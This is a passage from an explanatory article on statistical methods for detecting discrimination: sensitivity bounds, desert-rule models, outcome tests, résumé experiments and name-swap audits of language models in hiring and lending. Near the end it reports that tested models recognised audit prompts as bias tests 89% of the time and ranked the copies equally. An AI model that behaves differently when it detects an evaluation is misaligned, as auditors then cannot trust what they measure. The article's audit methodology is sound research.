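| Women with a degree | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Men without a degree | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Women without a degree | 125 | 25 | 20% |

The totals match the original table exactly, with 360 men and 70 women accepted, but the ten-point gap has disappeared. The record cannot distinguish this university from one that discriminates. The arithmetic follows a simple rule when the missing characteristic has the same effect in both groups:

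gap it creates = its effect on acceptance × difference in how common it is

If a degree raises the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points and is 25 points more common among men, it explains 40 × 0.25 = 10 points, which is the whole gap between men and women. If a degree raised acceptance by only 20 points, it would have to be 50 points more common among men to explain the whole gap. If it raised acceptance by 40 points but was only 10 points more common among men, it would explain four points and leave six. Leaving degrees out of the comparison could also hide discrimination. If degrees were 25 points more common among women instead, the gap between equally qualified men and women would be 20 points.

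The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used similar reasoning in 1959 to defend the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause could explain the whole link only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Gaps in acceptance are usually much smaller, so a hidden cause could explain them much more easily. In computer science, for example, the men's acceptance rate is only 1.29 times the women's.

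The rule for a single yes-or-no characteristic is awkward to apply when the missing information could be a number, such as years of experience, or several things at once. Gaebler and colleagues use a more general method, which Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published in 2020. It describes the missing information by two shares:

- R²<sub>group</sub>, the share of the variation in group membership that it would explain, beyond what the recorded characteristics explain;
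- R²<sub>decision</sub>, the share of the variation in decisions that it would explain, beyond what group membership and the recorded characteristics explain.

Together they limit how far the estimated gap could move in either direction:

largest change = √[R²<sub>decision</sub> × R²<sub>group</sub> ÷ (1 − R²<sub>group</sub>)] × (s<sub>decision</sub> ÷ s<sub>group</sub>)

The two s's are the standard deviations of the decision and of group membership that remain before the missing information is added. For the missing degree, R²<sub>decision</sub> is 15.4% and R²<sub>group</sub> is 4.1%, and the standard deviations are 0.493 for the decision and 0.4 for group membership. The formula gives 0.10, the same ten points. Missing information of any form with the same two R² values could move the gap by at most that much.

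The analyst must still judge which shares are realistic. One way is to remove some recorded characteristics, measure how much they would have explained, and consider whether anything as important could be missing. In the charging study, missing information as important as criminal history or the involvement of a weapon would not have reversed the sign of the result for race or for sex. Missing information as important as the alleged offences or the police district could have reversed the result for race, and came close to the threshold for reversing the result for sex.

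A reversal for race would mean little by itself, because the estimate was less than one point from zero. The possible size of the true effect matters more. It could exceed 13 points if the missing information was as important as everything in the file except the alleged offences. That is an extreme case, given how much the file contained, and Gaebler and colleagues reasonably conclude that perceived race and sex probably had limited effects on charging in this county.

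### Modelling the bias itself

Splitting the gap into explained and unexplained parts requires further assumptions. Žliobaitė and colleagues, for example, justify the mean rates by assuming that decision-makers adjust an honest score by a fixed amount for sex. An analyst can partly check this if the file contains scores. Such an adjustment changes decisions only near the threshold, so a large gap among applicants with outstanding scores would count against the assumption.

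They also assume that the historical decisions contain no redlining or other discrimination through a proxy. Suppose the university would have accepted 40% of applicants in both programmes, but set a stricter standard for medicine because so many women apply to it. Without that stricter standard, men and women would have had the same overall acceptance rate, so the whole 22-point gap would be discrimination. The formula would still count 12 of those points as explained.

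Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, take a different approach. They treat each recorded decision as a possibly mistaken version of the decision the person deserved, which they call the desert decision. Nobody observes it, but they show how to estimate the probability that a person with given characteristics deserved a positive decision. They make three main assumptions:

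1. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, what they deserve does not depend on their group.
2. Unfairness runs in one direction. The deprived group never gets a positive decision it doesn't deserve, and the favoured group is never refused one it does deserve.
3. The file contains an auxiliary characteristic that helps to predict what people deserve but does not affect how often unfairness distorts the decision.

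The invented university shows how this works if programme is the auxiliary characteristic. Let τ be the share of applicants to a programme who deserve admission, α the chance that the university rejects a deserving woman, and β the chance that it accepts an undeserving man. For each programme:

women's acceptance rate = τ(1 − α)

men's acceptance rate = τ + (1 − τ)β

Each programme has its own τ, but α and β are the same in both, so the four acceptance rates give four equations in four unknowns. The solution is α = β = 10%, which differs noticeably from the result of the mean-rate calculation.

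| | Mean of the men's and women's rates | Desert decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fair rate in medicine | 20% | 16.7% |
| Fair rate in computer science | 40% | 38.9% |
| Women who lost a place | 50 | 21 |
| Men who gained a place | 50 | 66 |
| Unexplained part of the gap | 10 points | 8.7 points |

Most applicants do not deserve admission under the desert rule's model, so 10% of the undeserving men is a larger number than 10% of the deserving women. The rule therefore finds more favoured men than rejected women. The mean-rate method assumes that bias helps and harms equal shares of all applicants. Both models fit the admissions table perfectly, so the table cannot show which is right.

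An analyst can check some consequences of the assumptions. The favoured group's acceptance rate must be at least as high as the deprived group's at each value of the auxiliary characteristic, and changing that characteristic must move both groups' rates in the same direction. The university's figures meet both conditions, but so would figures from many universities where the assumptions are false. For example, if interviewers in medicine were more prejudiced than those in computer science, programme would not be a valid auxiliary characteristic.

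Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The auxiliary characteristic was the quality of the résumé, which the experimenters had set as high or low. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of the decisions differed from what the applicant deserved, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.4%. Most of these were refusals of deserving Black applicants, and favouritism towards white applicants was comparatively rare. In one cluster of 100 to 200 applications, nearly all for jobs as sales representatives, they estimated that a deserving applicant with a Black-sounding name had around a 60% chance of being refused.

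The 1.6% share of wrong decisions adds little to the raw gap of 3.2%. The experimenters assigned the names at random, with half the résumés in each group, so if unfairness runs in only one direction, the share has to be about half that gap. The method's main contribution is to separate discrimination against Black applicants from favouritism towards white ones, which requires résumé quality to be a valid auxiliary characteristic. It would not be valid if, for example, employers noticed honours and extra skills on white applicants' résumés but overlooked them on Black applicants'.

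Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when their assumptions fail. In simulations that met all the assumptions, about 95% of their intervals contained the true share of wrong decisions. This fell to about 84% when the deprived group had a 10% chance of getting an undeserved positive decision and the favoured group had a 10% chance of being refused a deserved one. For the résumé data, mild or moderate violations changed the results little, but severe ones changed them substantially. If the invented university violated the assumptions by accepting 2% of undeserving women, the estimated fair rates would fall from 16.7% to 14.8% in medicine and from 38.9% to 37.5% in computer science.

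## Checking the result with later outcomes and with experiments

A sensitivity analysis shows how important a missing characteristic would have to be to change the result, but not whether one exists. Without a record of every relevant characteristic, an analyst can still check the result by looking at how the accepted people did afterwards, or by running an experiment in which only a person's apparent group varies.

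### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white applicants, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. In police searches, the sign of discrimination is a lower success rate, because officers who search one group on weaker evidence should find something less often.

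The test needs no data on qualifications, because a strength missing from applicants' files, such as a good reference, should show up in how often they repay.

Suppose the invented university followed the people it admitted to computer science and recorded who finished the degree.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Finished the degree | 63 (90% of those accepted) | 288 (80% of those accepted) |

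The women finished more often, which suggests that they faced a higher bar. These figures could arise even if the male and female applicants were equally capable. For example, 35% of the applicants of each sex might have a 90% chance of finishing, another 10% a 45% chance, and the rest a lower chance. If the university admits everyone with a 90% chance but only men from the group with a 45% chance, the additional men lower the men's completion rate to 80%.

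### Why success rates can mislead

Repayment rates can differ between groups even when lenders do not discriminate, contrary to Becker's argument that the rates should then be equal even if one group is less creditworthy on average. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a counterexample using police searches. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband, and the others have a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can tell the types apart and search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, regardless of race. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates discrimination against Black drivers where there is none.

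The success rates would be the same if officers searched Black drivers at a 10% risk but white drivers only at a 60% risk. A success rate averages over everyone beyond the bar, most of whom may be far from it, whereas the bar determines what happens to borderline, or marginal, cases. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises whenever the groups' risk distributions differ, meaning that different shares of each group fall at each level of risk.

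### Requiring two signs at once

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a stricter rule, the robust outcome test. It indicates discrimination only if a group has both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes among the people accepted. Both conditions hold in the computer science programme, and chance would not easily explain either difference (z is about 2.6 for acceptance and 2.4 for completion).

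The extra requirement prevents many false alarms. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, so the ordinary outcome test suggests that the bank held the first group to a higher standard. The robust test reaches no conclusion, because the bank also accepts the first group more often.

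The guarantee depends on a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. When people are grouped by their chance of repaying, from 10% to 20% and so on up, the deprived group's share of each level must never switch between rising and falling. Roughly, this means that good risks are about as hard to tell from bad ones in one group as in the other.

If the condition holds, one group's chances of repaying are at least as good as the other's, both overall and among the people above any given bar. Suppose the bank does not hold the deprived group to a higher bar. If the deprived group has the better chances, the bank must accept at least as large a share of its applicants as of the favoured group's. If it has the worse chances, its borrowers cannot repay more often. So if the deprived group is accepted less often and its borrowers repay more often, its bar must be higher.

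Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint of *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* shows how the test goes wrong without the condition. A bank again applies one 50% bar to everybody:

| | Accepted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 62% |
| Second group | 38% | 67% |

Both signs point to discrimination against the second group, although the bank applies the same threshold to both groups. The second group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so the bank can more easily tell good risks from bad ones in that group.

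The university's figures could have arisen in the same way if we no longer assume that the sexes are equally capable. If 70 of the women have a 90% chance of finishing and the other 130 a 20% chance, while 360 of the men have an 80% chance and the other 440 a 40% chance, a single bar of 60% produces the table above. Simoiu and colleagues construct a worse case, in which the same search and success rates could result from a lower bar for either group. They consider such cases quite ordinary. For instance, innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously around the police, which makes them harder to distinguish from the guilty.

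### Evidence for the robust test

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition against estimated risks in four settings: loan defaults on an online lending platform, reoffending, contraband in police searches, and law school applicants' chances of passing the bar exam. In each setting, it held approximately but not exactly. The risk estimates are imperfect, partly because nobody observes whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

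The researchers then used these risks to simulate decisions with many combinations of thresholds for Black and white people. When the robust test found discrimination, it nearly always identified the correct group as the one discriminated against. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured.

They also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research. The California records are not detailed enough to check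 the condition directly, so the findings rely on the condition having roughly held for police stops elsewhere.

The test gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how large the discrimination is, so it can support a conditional gap but not replace one. It also needs an outcome that is free of bias. If lecturers at the invented university marked women down, fewer women would finish, and the evidence that women were held to a higher standard could disappear.

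### When the two signs conflict

An inconclusive result is not evidence of fair treatment, because the test tends to miss moderate discrimination when one group's chances of a good outcome are much better overall. That group then tends to have both the higher acceptance rate and the better outcomes, which makes the result inconclusive. In the simulations, this happened most with law school admissions, where the groups' chances of passing the bar exam differed greatly.

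Search rates and success rates often conflict in real records. Simoiu and colleagues studied 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In 42 of the departments, the two rates supported opposite conclusions about whether officers searched Black drivers on less evidence than white drivers. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, which suggests that they required less evidence to search Black drivers. But they found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of those of white drivers, which suggests that they required more.

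To resolve such conflicts, the researchers fitted a model that estimates each group's bar and risk distribution together. In Raleigh, the estimated bar was a 6% chance of contraband for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The results across all 100 departments were as follows:

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
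| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Asian drivers, whose two signs conflict, the estimated bar is close to the one for white drivers. But the model assumes a particular shape for the risk distributions. Gaebler and Goel, one of whom helped develop the model, later warned that its results are sensitive to that choice and that the data alone do not determine them. The estimated bars are useful supporting evidence, but weaker than two signs that agree.

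### Résumé experiments

An experimenter who assigns group membership at random does not have to assume ignorability, because unrecorded traits cannot then differ systematically between the groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, names such as Emily or Lakisha were the only systematic difference between the two groups of applicants, so the callback gap of 3.2 percentage points estimates the effect of the names.

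*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, with more than 83,000 fictitious applications for jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. About 25% of the applicants with distinctively white names heard back, according to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, and the rate for distinctively Black names was 2.1 percentage points lower. This gap is two-thirds the size of the 2004 one. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is much closer to 1, at about 0.92 instead of 0.67, because employers replied far more often.

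Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that should keep the expected share of wrongly named companies to 5%, or about one of the 23. The average difference between men and women was not significant, but the gender gap varied even more between firms than the racial gap did, as happens when some employers favour men and others favour women.

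These experiments measure one step in hiring. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that they cannot easily cover jobs that people get through friends or by applying in person. They also record single incidents, not the effect of many incidents over a lifetime.

### Running the experiment on a model

An auditor can submit the same file to a model in two separate requests and change only the group marker, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. The test still measures the effect of the marker, not of race or sex itself. *What's in a Name?* (2024) emphasises this limitation for tests that change names.

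Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models, which generate text and can answer questions about a résumé. They matched fictitious candidates to 6,006 real job postings, making 24,024 pairs that differed only in having a distinctively white or Black name, and asked each model whether to call the candidate. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443:

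gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

This table gives the results for six of the models, with positive numbers favouring white or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points | 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 points | −0.03 points (not significant) |
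| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 points (not significant) | 0.11 points (not significant) |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and the largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Only one model was from 2023, so there is little evidence about the older generation, but the results for the later models are consistent across eight developers.

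A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of them all. The published figures imply that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the white one, so most of the changes cancelled out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem when models summarise résumés for a later assessment. Changing the name altered the evaluative language in the summaries, which made hiring decisions unstable in both directions, and an ordinary fairness audit might miss this. Auditors should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap.

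Tests of newer models have found even less. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the racial gap was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance. But the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could not rule out small penalties when models ranked loan applicants or patients against each other.

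These tests are difficult partly because models can identify them. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models a request to rank four copies of one profile under different names, and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked all the copies equally, and did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby. The researchers therefore mixed profiles of different quality to disguise the comparison. In these rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any difference in race or sex that the researchers measured, so an auditor needs to vary the order of the candidates.

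### How the design of an audit affects the answer

The direction of a gap can depend on which decision the auditor asks a model to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times more likely to hire the women. Yet they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man, a gap that an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

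The result also depends on what else changes with the marker of group membership. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the role the researchers gave it. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". When the male and female versions of 300 résumés differed only in name, title and pronouns, the male versions still received higher estimates from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

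More realistic tests can also produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the hiring task led to differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these differences. An auditor should therefore use the same instructions, documents and output format as the employer.

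### Why a zero difference can coexist with a large gap

Changing the group marker leaves any proxies in the file unchanged. For example, the model trained on the invented university's biased decisions accepted 33% of men and 27% of women without using sex as an input. The audit would therefore show no difference for any applicant, despite the raw gap of six points.

The auditor has to change the proxy to find such an effect. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They submitted each application to four small language models twice, first with its own neighbourhood's details and then with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the application never stated their race.

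Three of the four models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the applications in their original form and 34.0% with the white neighbourhood's details. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that most strongly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but an audit that changed only names would have been a poor guide to how the model treats neighbourhoods.

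The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it rejected both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, which could leave an applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not reliably reduce the disparities.

These results need careful interpretation because the applications stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright, which is a much clearer signal than a postcode. Real lenders had also rejected all of these applications, so the gaps may not be typical of mortgage applicants in general.

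*PopResume* tries to separate the effect of sex or race on a model's score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications, and an effect through names and home states. It uses about 61,000 artificial résumés in which education, experience, names and home states vary as they do across the US population. Of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, six showed an effect only through names and home states. In six others, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out. Direct effects also appeared in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumés did not state sex or race. A model can respond only to what is in the résumé, so these effects probably reflect clues that the researchers' broad categories for names and places did not capture.

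People's decisions can show the same pattern. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers based the difference in work experience between the résumés on an earlier experiment in which employers rejected Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones.

| Set | Names | Work experience |
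|---|---|---|
| A | White | Typical of white applicants |
| B | Black | Typical of white applicants |
| C | Black | What Black applicants would have after that earlier discrimination |

A standard résumé experiment compares only A with B, and that difference was small and not statistically significant. Managers' ratings of how likely they were to hire the applicant were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower for C than for A. Most of the disadvantage therefore came through work experience, even though the researchers had told the managers how the difference in experience arose. An auditor can give a model the same three sets if there is evidence of how earlier discrimination changed the résumés.
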